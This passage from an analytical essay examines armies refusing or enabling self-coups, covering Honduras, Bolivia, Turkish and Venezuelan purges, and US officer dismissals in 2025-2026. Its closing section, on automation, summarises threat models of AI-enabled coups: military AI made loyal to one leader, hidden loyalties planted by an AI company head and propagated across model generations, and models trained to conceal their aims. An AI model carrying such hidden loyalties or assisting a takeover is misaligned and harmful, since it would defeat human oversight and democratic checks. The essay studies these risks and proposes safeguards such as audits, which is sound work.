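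There are also too few cases to separate the explanations. Fujimori and Saied were both popular, both shut down the bodies that might have ruled against them, and both had something to offer their armies. With only nine attempts in one dataset and many possible causes, a scholar can usually find a pattern, but one new case can contradict it.

### Perpetrators, accomplices, bystanders and custodians

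The political scientists Aurel Croissant and David Kuehn study a wider group of cases that includes gradual backsliding. They sort armies into four roles. Perpetrators end democracy themselves, usually by a coup. Accomplices help a leader dismantle it, bystanders do nothing, and custodians resist. *Autocratization and the Military* (Croissant and Kuehn, 2024) found all four roles in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East after 1991. Soldiers often stood by, and their resistance rarely helped to stop a leader.

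The two are now building a dataset of all 54 episodes of democratic backsliding since the end of the Cold War, with funding until 2028, according to GIGA's *Militaries and Democratic Backsliding Since the End of the Cold War*. *Beyond the Coup D'état*, a conference paper from the project, presents preliminary results, which they call "first descriptive insights", on how the four roles vary by region and whether they are associated with different outcomes. Such associations cannot yet show that an army's behavior caused a democracy to survive.

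The bystander label covers both an army that stays in barracks while a legislature passes a bad law and one that stays there while the president's armed supporters seize the legislature, though only the first is doing its job.

Armies can also change roles during a president's seizure of power. In *Dynamic Pathways of Military Behaviour Within Episodes of Democratic Backsliding*, Wintergerst and Cohausz report early results from a small pilot study in which several armies became more or less involved as events developed. They plan to examine whether elections and mass protests explain these shifts. Guatemala's generals went from tolerating Serrano to removing him within a week. In a dataset with one label per episode, coding them as either accomplices or custodians would be partly wrong.

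### Honduras and Bolivia

Armies also like to call themselves "custodians". In Honduras in 2009 and Bolivia in 2019, officers helped remove presidents whom critics accused of breaking the constitution, and people still disagree about whether these were coups.

President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a nonbinding poll for June 28, 2009, on whether the November ballot should include a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Opponents believed he wanted to abolish the ban on presidential reelection, which the constitution did not allow anyone to change. Courts ruled the poll illegal. When Zelaya told the army to distribute the ballots anyway, its chief, General Romeo Vásquez, refused. Zelaya fired him, the Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement, and Zelaya led a crowd to an air force base to collect the ballots himself. On the morning of the poll, soldiers took Zelaya from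 his house and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress accepted a resignation letter that he said was forged and made its own leader president.

Defenders of the removal say that Zelaya was defying the courts, that the Supreme Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, and that Congress chose a civilian successor, who held the scheduled election that November. Critics answer that the warrant entitled soldiers to bring him before a judge, not to fly him out of the country. The constitution forbade the expulsion of Hondurans, and the army's chief lawyer admitted that sending Zelaya abroad had broken the law. Congress also gave him no chance to defend himself, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat as one sign of a "legislative coup," the removal of a president without proper procedure. A Honduran truth commission concluded in 2011 that the removal had been a coup, and also blamed Zelaya for ignoring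 the courts.

The critics are right about Zelaya's removal, but Vásquez's earlier refusal is much easier to defend. He declined to carry out an order that judges had already ruled illegal, and he left the president in office. If the army had stopped there, Zelaya would have had trouble holding his poll, and prosecutors could have brought an ordinary case against him.

Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, lost a referendum in 2016 on whether he could run for a fourth term, but in 2017 the constitutional court let him run anyway. Chin and Wright cite the decision as an example of a blow to democracy that was not a self-coup, because it followed a legal procedure. After the election of October 2019, officials stopped publishing the quick count for almost a day. When they resumed, Morales's lead was just over the ten points he needed to avoid a runoff. Weeks of protests followed, and police units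 mutinied. On November 10, auditors from the Organization of American States reported serious irregularities, and Morales promised a new election. That afternoon the head of the armed forces, General Williams Kaliman, publicly suggested that Morales resign. Morales resigned within hours and left for Mexico.

On one reading, Morales had ignored the voters twice, and the army only advised a president who had already lost control of the streets and the police. Kaliman cited a law that lets the high command suggest solutions to conflicts. On the other reading, a suggestion from the army's commander is an ultimatum, and Morales had just agreed to a new election in which voters could have settled the matter. Some statisticians also disputed the auditors' claim that the late votes looked suspicious. An opposition senator, Jeanine Áñez, became interim president in a session that lacked a quorum,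 and within days she issued a decree shielding soldiers from prosecution while they restored order. Security forces killed about twenty people in two operations against Morales's supporters. Áñez's government eventually held an election in October 2020, and Morales's party won easily.

Kaliman had a weaker legal case than Vásquez because no court had ruled against Morales or ordered his arrest. Officers in both countries could sincerely call themselves defenders of the constitution, which is why Harig distrusts general rules requiring armies to protect democracy. The day before he suggested that Morales resign, Kaliman had said that the army would never confront the people. He was refusing to use force for Morales, but not telling him what to do. If Kaliman had said nothing more, Morales might still have fallen because the police had already deserted him, but the army would not have asked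 him to resign.

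## Purges, loyalty tests and the remaking of an officer corps

Jair Bolsonaro appointed the army commander who refused him in 2022, and Pedro Castillo replaced service chiefs the year before the armed forces abandoned him. Neither had made sure that his commanders would obey him. A more careful leader can install loyal commanders before giving an order that others might refuse. He rarely has to break the law to do this, since most constitutions let him appoint and dismiss commanders, and he does not have to reveal what he plans to order them to do.

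### Changing an army without confronting it

A leader can remove the check with several measures, most of which also have innocent uses:

| Measure | What the leader does | Effect on the officers who stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissals** | Fires commanders who object or who served his rivals | They expect an objection to end their careers |
| **Control of promotions** | Picks generals himself or strikes names from lists | Colonels adjust to his views years before they hold an important command |
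| **Removing military lawyers** | Replaces the people who can call an order illegal | Commanders may never hear that an order is a crime |
| **Loyalty questions** | Asks candidates about past elections or policies | They hide their doubts from him and from one another |
| **Prosecutions** | Charges or investigates officers, including retired ones | They cannot count on being safe once they leave |
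| **Favors** | Hands out jobs, money or protection from discipline | They have something to lose if he falls |
| **Rival forces** | Builds a militia or guard outside the army's command | They doubt that refusing would stop anything |

In *Trump’s Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense* (2025), the political scientist Lindsay Cohn explains how dismissals affect the officers who remain. People who think their organization is going wrong can leave, speak up, or stay quiet. Firing generals for their opinions shows other officers that speaking up brings punishment, so they either leave or go along. The officers most willing to object are probably also the most likely to leave, so the army loses them even if the leader never identifies them.

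Fear also makes it harder for officers to act together. Officers who suspect that frank remarks will reach the leader's office stop making them. Each may then conclude that he is alone in his doubts, even when most of the others privately share them.

### Coup-proofing and its trade-offs

Scholars call these measures coup-proofing when a leader takes them to keep the armed forces from removing him. One of the most common is filling the top posts with people loyal to the leader or his group, which Cohn calls "stacking." Many leaders have good reason to fear a coup, and an elected leader who guards against one may be protecting his voters' choice.

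Loyal officers who protect a president from a coup can also help him stay in power illegally. Suppose five commanders have troops near the capital, and each has a 10% chance of being personally loyal to the president. The chance that at least one is a loyalist is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That would be the chance that one of them betrayed a coup plot involving all five, and also the chance that the president could find a commander to close the legislature for him. If he stacks the officer corps with loyalists so that each commander's chance of being loyal rises to 30%, both chances rise to about 83%.

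Real commanders influence one another, so the numbers are only an illustration. But they fit Grewal's finding that new democracies with weak armies had fewer coups and more takeovers by elected leaders. They also suggest that coup-proofing is less worthwhile where a coup was already very unlikely, because it reduces that risk only slightly while making a takeover by the president more likely.

A rival force, such as a presidential guard, can likewise either defend a leader against rebel soldiers or shut down a parliament if the army refuses to. Building one is dangerous for the leader because the army may strike before the new force is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), a study of dictatorships, treats this retaliation as a significant risk and the timing of such measures as essential to their success.

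Stacking can also make soldiers more willing to use force at home. If a leader recruits mostly from one ethnic or political group, soldiers may see protesters as strangers and be less reluctant to hurt them. Cohn says the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

Coup-proofing usually reduces an army's fighting ability. Commanders chosen for loyalty are often less competent, and they avoid giving the leader bad news. Cohn attributes Saddam Hussein's surprise at the speed of the American advance in 2003 largely to generals who would not tell him the truth. Sudden removals also disrupt an organization that fills almost every job from within, since each replacement leaves another vacancy.

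The most extreme example is Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938, which removed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and most of its senior army commanders. IBTimes UK's *Retired Generals Warn Hegseth's Officer Purges Leave the US Military Exposed* cites a quantitative analysis that found the purge worsened Soviet performance early in the war with Germany. Stalin had many of these officers shot, so the case is weak evidence of how much damage a few early retirements would do.

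### Turkey: trials, then a real coup attempt

Turkey's elected leaders had more reason than most to fear their army. It forced out four governments between 1960 and 1997, and in April 2007 the general staff posted a warning on its website against the ruling party's candidate for president.

That year prosecutors began investigating Ergenekon, an alleged secret network of nationalists who wanted to overthrow the government. A court convicted most of the 275 defendants in 2013 and sentenced İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the general staff, to life in prison. In a separate case called Sledgehammer, a court convicted more than 300 officers in 2012 of planning a coup in 2003. Much of the evidence was computer files supposedly written in 2003, but some contained traces of software that did not exist until years later. A retrial acquitted all 236 remaining Sledgehammer defendants in 2015, and in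 2019 judges found no proof that the Ergenekon network had existed.

The acquittals came too late to restore the old officer corps. By mid-2011 more than forty generals and admirals were in jail. That July the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force quit in protest, which allowed the government to fill their posts as well.

The trials also helped a faction loyal to Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, rather than to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister and Gülen's ally. Many of the police and prosecutors behind the cases were Gülen's followers. According to the government and many independent analysts, his followers in the army rose into posts that the arrests had opened. The two men fell out in 2013. On July 15, 2016, part of the military attempted a coup. Aircraft bombed parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters.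 The government blamed Gülen, who denied responsibility.

The coup failed partly because crowds resisted it and partly because most commanders would not join. Officers who refused illegal orders that night protected an elected government from other soldiers. Any government would have arrested the plotters and removed their accomplices, so some of what followed was ordinary self-defense.

But the dismissals went far beyond the people who had carried out the coup. On July 27 the government expelled 149 generals and admirals, about 42% of the 358 then serving, by decree and without individual trials. Over the next five years it dismissed more than 20,000 military personnel. It also closed the military academies, opened a new university for officers under the defense ministry, and moved the gendarmerie, a militarized police force, fully under the interior ministry.

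The air force lost hundreds of pilots and invited former ones back. Even so, Turkey sent troops into northern Syria five weeks after the coup attempt, and the operation shows that an army can lose two-fifths of its generals and still fight. The troops needed about six months to take the town of al-Bab, though, and the purge may have slowed them.

Erdoğan, by then president, governed under a state of emergency for two years and narrowly won a referendum in 2017 that greatly strengthened his office. No general obstructed him, but this is weak evidence that the purge removed a democratic safeguard, because no general should have obstructed a referendum. A small incident in August 2024 is more informative about the officers who remain. Newly graduated lieutenants raised their swords and chanted that they were soldiers of Mustafa Kemal, the republic's secular founder. The military expelled five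 of them and three of their superiors.

### Venezuela: rewards and informers

In April 2002, officers removed Venezuela's elected president, Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992. Loyal soldiers restored him within two days. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, then made the army much harder to turn against them.

They promoted many officers to general or admiral. In 2019 Admiral Craig Faller, then head of US Southern Command, said that Venezuela had about 2,000 generals and admirals. The much larger US military had 817 in March 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. A general who shares command with so many others controls few troops and needs the cooperation of many colleagues to threaten or refuse the president effectively.

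Many officers also received jobs running parts of the economy. In 2016 Maduro put the defense minister in charge of food distribution during severe shortages and created a military company for mining and oil services. The next year he made a general head of the state oil company. These jobs offered chances for corruption, which gives officers a second reason to stay loyal to a leader, because a new government might prosecute them.

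Chávez built a civilian militia that answered to the president, and Maduro claimed in 2025 that it had 4.5 million members. Outside analysts think that the real number is far lower and that few members could fight. But the militia gives the president another armed organization, and its members can report on their neighbors.

Officers had more reason to fear Venezuela's military counterintelligence service. Reuters reported in 2019 that Cuban advisers had helped rebuild the service under agreements signed in 2008, and that it had grown from a few hundred agents to at least 1,500. Human rights groups and United Nations investigators documented that it tortured soldiers suspected of plotting. Rafael Acosta Arévalo, a navy captain, died in custody in June 2019, days after agents arrested him.

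The army stood by Maduro in 2017, when he sidelined the elected legislature, and in April 2019, when opposition leaders called on soldiers to rise and only a few dozen did. More than a thousand soldiers deserted to Colombia that year, most of them from the lower ranks. After the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published tallies from over 80% of the voting machines that showed its candidate winning by about two to one. Maduro claimed victory, and the defense minister declared the armed forces' loyalty to him.

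These measures did not protect Maduro from US forces, who captured him in January 2026. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) lists the operation among recent American actions abroad. A better Venezuelan army might also have failed against the United States, so his capture is only suggestive evidence that coup-proofing weakens an army.

### American dismissals since January 2025

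Donald Trump dismissed Defense Secretary Mark Esper after the 2020 election for insufficient loyalty. Soon after returning to office, he began dismissing uniformed leaders as well.

On February 21, 2025, Trump fired General Charles "CQ" Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 16 months into a four-year term. Cohn writes that no president had fired a chairman before, and that the term overlaps elections so that the chairman serves the state and not one leader. Trump replaced him with Dan Caine, a retired three-star general who had held none of the posts the law requires, so Trump had to waive that rule. The same evening the administration removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer. In The Hill's *Does Trump's Pentagon purge have any precedent?*, experts said they knew of no earlier case of a president ousting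 so many top military leaders at once.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dismissed the Army's and Air Force's top uniformed lawyers. Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military* names a Navy lawyer too, while Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, says the Navy post was vacant. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. This reason is more troubling than a complaint about poor legal work would be, because a lawyer's job sometimes requires blocking an order. If lawyers say nothing, generals can also more easily claim that they were only obeying orders.

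By late October 2026 Hegseth had fired or forced out nearly two dozen generals, admirals and other military leaders, according to Miller (2026), in *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner*. The lists by Cook and by Scribner (2026), in *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*, mix several kinds of departure:

| Kind of departure | Main examples |
|---|---|
| **Fired** | Brown, Franchetti, Slife and the service lawyers (February 2025); General Timothy Haugh, head of the National Security Agency, and Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield, the US representative to NATO's military committee (April 2025); Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (August 2025); General David Hodne and Major General William Green (April 2026) |
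| **Told to retire, or reportedly forced to** | General James Mingus, Army vice chief; General Randy George, Army chief (April 2026); Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia (October 2026) |
| **Retired early, for disputed reasons** | General David Allvin, Air Force chief; Admiral Alvin Holsey, head of Southern Command |
| **Career not extended** | General Chris Donahue, Army commander in Europe (July 2026) |
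| **Civilian appointees** | Navy Secretary John Phelan, reportedly fired (April 2026); Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, resigned (August 2026) |

The nearly two dozen American officers removed were at most about 3% of the generals and admirals serving in March 2025, while Turkey expelled 42% of its generals and admirals in one decree. But the American removals included some of the most senior officers. The administration removed three of the eight members of the Joint Chiefs in January 2025 (Brown, Franchetti and George), and a fourth, Allvin, left halfway through his term.

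Hegseth removed George five weeks into the American war with Iran. ABC News' *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (2026) reports that Hegseth told George to retire immediately, although his term ran until 2027. The Pentagon gave no reason, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that it had given none for many earlier firings. The Daily Beast quotes a CBS News report in which an unnamed source said Hegseth wanted someone who would carry out his and Trump's plans for the Army. General Christopher LaNeve, Hegseth's former military aide, temporarily took the post. As vice chief, he was next in line, but he held that position only because Trump had nominated him to replace Mingus.

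Driscoll was a political appointee, so his resignation on August 31 was not a military purge. Scribner reports that Driscoll had an icy relationship with Hegseth and was concerned about the state of the Army. Two sources cited in ABC News' *A top general pushed out at Pentagon's Joint Staff* (2026) said that Hegseth removed Sylvia, the Joint Staff's chief planner, two months later and that Sylvia had since retired. Sylvia's predecessor had also left early after reportedly clashing with Hegseth.

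### Promotions, interviews and threats

Hegseth has also influenced who becomes a general. In March 2026, Michigan Public's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026) carried NPR's report that he had stopped four Army colonels, two of them Black and two of them women, from becoming one-star generals. NBC then reported that he had canceled the promotions of at least a dozen minority and female officers across the services, according to *Hegseth’s War on America’s Military*, a commentary reposted by Reader Supported News.

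A US president can legally strike names from a promotion list, but a board of senior officers normally makes the selection, and political appointees rarely intervene over individual colonels. If three in ten of the Army's candidates were Black or female, someone striking four names at random would choose only from that group less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the pattern alone would not prove a loyalty test. Hegseth might have objected to the officers' work on diversity programs, or to something else in their records. IBTimes UK reports that he has denied that anyone told him to single out Black and female officers.

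Trump has also become personally involved in choosing senior officers. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he had begun meeting candidates for four-star rank. Earlier presidents had seldom met all of them. The White House said he wanted to make sure they were fighters, not bureaucrats. A president may reasonably want to meet the people who will command his wars, and nobody has published evidence that Trump asked them about elections or loyalty. But officers who expect such a meeting may spend the years before it avoiding saying anything that would count against them.

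Officers may remain at risk after they retire. In January 2025 Hegseth withdrew General Mark Milley's security detail and ordered a review of his conduct as chairman. A year later he tried to punish Senator Mark Kelly, a retired captain, for the "illegal orders" video. James McPherson, a retired rear admiral, said in an interview broadcast by OPB that senior officers now wonder whether the administration will look up something they said or did years ago at a much lower rank.

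Favors have been less common, but one drew wide attention. In 2026 the Army suspended Apache helicopter pilots who had hovered outside the home of the singer Kid Rock, a prominent Trump supporter. Hegseth reversed the suspension and, according to the reposted commentary, also stopped the investigation. Although the flight itself was a minor matter, officers who watch a politician cancel discipline in a case like this have reason to think that political sympathies can protect them.

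The United States has no equivalent of Venezuela's militia, but the president commands tens of thousands of armed federal agents outside the military. In a self-coup, they could carry out some of the tasks that soldiers refused.

### One in five generals

The cuts in senior posts are a separate policy from the firings, though Hegseth has sometimes presented the two together. In May 2025 he ordered the services to cut at least 20% of four-star posts, 20% of National Guard generals, and another 10% of generals and admirals overall (order reprinted in Seapower, 2025). The Associated Press estimated that this would eliminate about nine four-star posts and 80 lower ones (carried by OPB, 2025). In September 2026 he doubled the overall cut to 20%, to be completed by January 1, 2027. That would remove about 170 generals and admirals and leave about 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon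 to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026).

According to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026), Hegseth said in a speech at Quantico on September 30 that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals through firings or position cuts. The Associated Press account of the same speech, carried by ABC News, describes a reduction that the services still had to complete. *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reports that on December 1 neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say whether they were meeting the target. "One in five" is therefore best read as a target that the Pentagon may or may not have reached. The two dozen or so firings would make up only about a seventh of the targeted cuts, even if all of them counted.

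The services can abolish a post without ending its holder's career, either by waiting for him to retire or by moving him elsewhere. The 2025 order did not say which they should do, according to *Military's 4-Star Officers to Be Reduced by 20% or More* (2025). But when about 850 people compete for 680 posts, all of them depend more on whoever decides which posts to keep. A large cut can therefore make officers cautious even if nobody chooses the posts for political reasons.

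### The case for the changes

The administration has a good argument that the military had too many generals. Their number rose by 31% between 1965 and 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). According to Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025), Hegseth pointed out that the country had 17 four- and five-star officers for 12 million troops in the Second World War and 44 for 2.1 million in 2025. Senators once proposed a 25% cut. CSIS's *Reducing the Number of Active Duty General/Flag Officers* argues that their proposal was excessive but accepts some of the concern about overhead. The administration's argument explains why posts were abolished, but not why particular generals were removed, including George, who had himself reduced the number of generals in the Army.

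Hegseth's second argument is about merit. He told generals in September 2025 that the military had promoted too many leaders because of race, gender quotas and "historic firsts," according to OPB's *Hegseth orders troops to watch his speech decrying a 'woke' military* (2025). Before taking office, he said that roughly a third of the most senior officers were "actively complicit" in politicizing the armed forces (Stars and Stripes, quoted by Joe.My.God.). A supporter writing in The American Spectator, in *The Uniform Is Not Invincible*, treats the firings as the start of repairing decades of politicization. If earlier administrations did choose officers for their politics, a new one would have reason to correct that, but it could do so more convincingly by publishing the standard it applied and showing that the officers it removed had failed to meet it.

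The third argument is that presidents are entitled to choose their commanders. Cohn agrees that Trump had the legal authority to remove the officers he fired in February. In *Purge? What Purge?*, the blogger cdrsalamander says that all presidents do this in their own way, and Salon (2026) notes that Abraham Lincoln went through five commanding generals in the Civil War. In *Is a Military Coup Unfolding at the Pentagon?*, Klippenstein says that many reporters covering the firings quote angry generals without noticing that civilian control is meant to let civilians overrule them. He is right that generals should not have a veto over their own dismissal, because an army whose leaders no president could remove would be far more dangerous than one whose leaders change too often.

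Critics mostly accept this right but object to how the administration has used it. Paul Eaton, a retired major general quoted by IBTimes UK, believes the aim is a force whose oath is "more to a person than to the constitution." Representative Adam Smith, in a statement published by House Armed Services Committee Democrats, accused Hegseth of firing officers for lacking the right ideology or personal loyalty. Over a dozen current and former officials described an atmosphere of "anxiety and mistrust" to The New York Times, according to The Daily Beast's *Top General Sounds Alert over Pentagon Pete's Unending Purge*.

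### Ordinary turnover or selection for loyalty?

Almost every top officer in January 2025 had reached that post under President Biden, so the fact that Trump fired Biden's nominees shows very little. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | What would suggest selection for loyalty | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated reasons** | None, or reasons that do not fit the officer's record | Officials usually gave none, or cited a loss of confidence |
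| **Timing** | Removal soon after unwelcome advice | Fits Kruse and reportedly Holsey; unclear for most others |
| **Successors** | Personal ties to the president or secretary, with weaker qualifications | Caine needed a waiver, and LaNeve had been Hegseth's aide; nobody has published a full comparison |
| **Promotion lists** | Names struck for past associations | Several canceled promotions, without public reasons |
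| **Abolished posts** | Cuts that fall mainly on critics or their offices | The Pentagon has not published a list; the Guard's cuts drew on its own earlier review |

Kruse's firing in August 2025 is among the most suggestive cases. It followed the leak of his agency's early finding that American strikes had done less damage to Iran's nuclear program than Trump claimed. Senator Mark Warner said the administration was using intelligence as a loyalty test, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Defense officials answered that the finding rested on limited information gathered the day after the strikes. Firing the head of an agency over a provisional report would teach his successor to avoid bad news, even if the analysts deserved criticism for weak work.

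Holsey's case is similar but less certain. Star Tribune's *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation*, which carries a New York Times report, says Hegseth soured on Holsey after Holsey raised questions about the strikes on suspected drug boats. Holsey announced his own retirement and has not publicly confirmed this account. If it is correct, he lost his command for raising doubts in the way Feaver and Kohn recommend.

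The most direct testimony about motives comes from 15 current and former Pentagon officials who spoke to CNN. According to Raw Story's *Insiders sound alarm as Pentagon loyalty purge goes off the rails*, they said the firings had less to do with performance than with loyalty or the perception of it. They also said that Hegseth and Trump's allies distrusted George partly because he had been an aide to Biden's defense secretary, a nonpolitical assignment. Some of these anonymous sources may be friends of the fired officers, but Hegseth's own explanation to lawmakers supports part of their account. He said it was "very difficult to change the culture of a department" with "the same officers that were there."

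This is fairly good evidence that the administration has removed some prominent officers for their perceived views or associations. It is much weaker evidence that the administration was looking for officers who would obey an illegal order, since a secretary who only wanted to end diversity programs might have fired many of the same people. The motive matters less to the officers who stay, because they can seldom be sure why their colleagues were fired, and saying less is the safest response in either case.

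Some senior officers still voice concerns. In the summer of 2026 the Navy's top admiral warned Hegseth that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, rejected claims that the department was in disarray and called generals' formal objections "standard." But an admiral may find it easier to report a shortage of ready destroyers than to tell Hegseth that an order is illegal.

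## What automation would do to military refusal

A president who purges an officer corps still has to give orders to the replacements, and some of them may refuse him too, as Bolsonaro's own army commander did. Automation could reduce the risk of refusal by doing the work of people who might have refused. The size of that reduction depends on whose work is automated, since an officer whose software only helps her work faster can still refuse.

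### Faster work and missing people

One way to judge a new system is to ask whether an operation could go ahead if the person using the system refused to take part. Suppose a planner can write a deployment order in ten minutes with software, when it used to take a day. She can still stop when she sees that the destination is parliament. If a president's aide can get the same plan directly from the software, no planner ever sees it. The same difference arises at each step an order takes:

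| Link | Software speeds up people's work | Software or machines replace people |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense minister** | Gets options and advice within minutes | The president sends orders straight into the command network |
| **Senior commanders** | Learn of events sooner and reach units faster | Units obey anyone with the right credentials, so a general's refusal stops nothing |
| **Staff** | Write plans in less time | One aide produces the plan alone |
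| **Lawyers** | Find statutes and precedents quickly | Software approves orders under rules that the president's lawyers wrote |
| **Field officers and troops** | Use drones to scout, then decide what to do | Armed machines guard the doors |

Automation can weaken military refusal as a safeguard simply by making operations faster. In Seoul in 2024, an airspace delay held up special forces helicopters and gave legislators time to gather. Software that cleared flights automatically would have removed that delay. But if the software had strictly enforced the airspace rule, it would have stopped the helicopters until someone overrode it, so the effect of automation depends largely on who has the power to override it.

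Replacing troops with robots would have mattered more in South Korea than in Brazil. Bolsonaro failed because two service chiefs refused, and robots would have helped him only if he could have commanded them without the chiefs. Yoon's senior commanders sent their units, so the remaining checks were field officers, reluctant soldiers and a crowd. A battalion commander could stop an order by not passing it on, because his men were waiting to hear it from him. The crowd slowed the soldiers partly because the soldiers did not want to hurt anyone, and a machine would hold back only if someone had designed it to.

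### How far the US military had automated by late 2026

The best-documented military uses of AI in the United States involve software that helps people analyze and plan. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A federal appeals court, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), wrote that the Department of War had used Claude "in connection with various military operations." Fox News reported that during the 2026 war with Iran, the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions.

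Some weapons, such as the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, can already select and fire at targets by themselves. A Pentagon directive updated in January 2023 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That rule addresses mistakes and unintended attacks, but it does little to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders, because a single operator loyal to the president can satisfy it.

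With these systems, occupying a parliament would still take soldiers. Automation is closer to changing staff work, where software could let a few trusted people prepare an operation that once needed a large headquarters.

### Counting the people who could refuse

Some invented numbers show how much the size of that group matters. Suppose a president's plan needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 0.1 chance of refusing, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough to stop the plan, it goes ahead only when all 20 comply:

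chance that at least one refuses = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If automation reduces the number of commanders the president needs to three, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If he needs only one, it falls to 10%. Each remaining commander is as likely to refuse as before, but the president needs fewer of them to comply.

This arithmetic overstates the protection a large army provides because it assumes that every commander is indispensable. If at least five of the 20 commanders must refuse to stop the president, the chance of stopping him is only about 4%. Automation would remove less protection from an army in which commanders can easily replace one another.

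The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Commanders attend the same schools, follow the same news and hear the same legal advice. Suppose that half the time an order looks plainly illegal, and each commander has a 19% chance of refusing it. The other half of the time it comes with a convincing legal opinion, and each has a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the results change considerably. They change again if the president selects 20 commanders for loyalty and so cuts each one's chance of refusing to 2%:

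| Who must cooperate | Plan fails if one refuses | Plan fails only if five refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent commanders | 88% | 4% |
| 20 commanders with shared beliefs | 58% | 16% |
| 20 independent commanders selected for loyalty | 33% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 independent commanders | 27% | Not applicable |
| 1 commander | 10% | Not applicable |

Shared beliefs among officers make it more likely that nobody refuses, but also more likely that many refuse together. That helps explain why a court ruling can be so valuable when a president can replace individual officers, since a ruling can change many officers' minds at once. Selecting officers for loyalty makes refusal less likely, whether by one officer or by many. This selection becomes easier as the group shrinks, because a president can vet three people much more thoroughly than 20.

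Identical machines are an extreme case of shared beliefs. If 20 armed units run copies of the same software and receive the same order and information, they will probably all comply or all refuse, as if they were one decision-maker. If that decision-maker has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the plan is also 10%. With 20 people who each have a 10% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them refuses and stops the plan is 88%.

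### An army loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest account of how automation could remove the need for consent in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withhold their help, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end that reliance. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledged that this was far beyond the systems of 2025.

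A leader could openly have military AI made loyal to himself. Heads of state often lawfully command their armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask that machines obey them. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Even careful designers would have trouble, because they would have to settle in advance what a machine should do when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree about what is legal, a problem Huntington left unresolved for human officers.

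AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to plant one. He could have AI systems do the tampering, so that no employee would know about it, and instruct each generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next. Eventually one generation would run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover, and detection methods should improve too.

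Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack an army's machines, design new weapons without employees who might expose the work, or find weak points in a constitution. These dangers reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to an expert AI adviser could ask it whether the army's machines were loyal enough to support a coup.

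Armies have good reasons to test automated systems slowly, but competition may push them to move faster. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, an army that waits could fall behind a rival that does not. Generals would weigh that visible threat against the risk of a coup, which others could easily dismiss as speculative. A war or an emergency would shorten testing further. A leader attempting a coup also would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

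For a self-coup, open loyalty is the most serious of these dangers. It requires capable machines and a command system that puts the president's orders above everything else, but no deception or breakthrough in hacking. The danger from hidden loyalty depends on whether it can be concealed from those trying to detect it, which nobody yet knows. The argument about competition is plausible but slightly incomplete, because rivalry with another country gives an army a reason to automate its front line, but not the guards at its own parliament. Still, a president could bring machines built for the front to the capital.

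Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers forbid their systems to assist coups and let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In the model above, that rule would restore some of the people whose consent a president needs, and using several suppliers would make it less likely that all the machines behave alike. A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Davidson and colleagues concede, but he would have to do so before the self-coup, when courts and legislators could still object.

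### The people machines would still need

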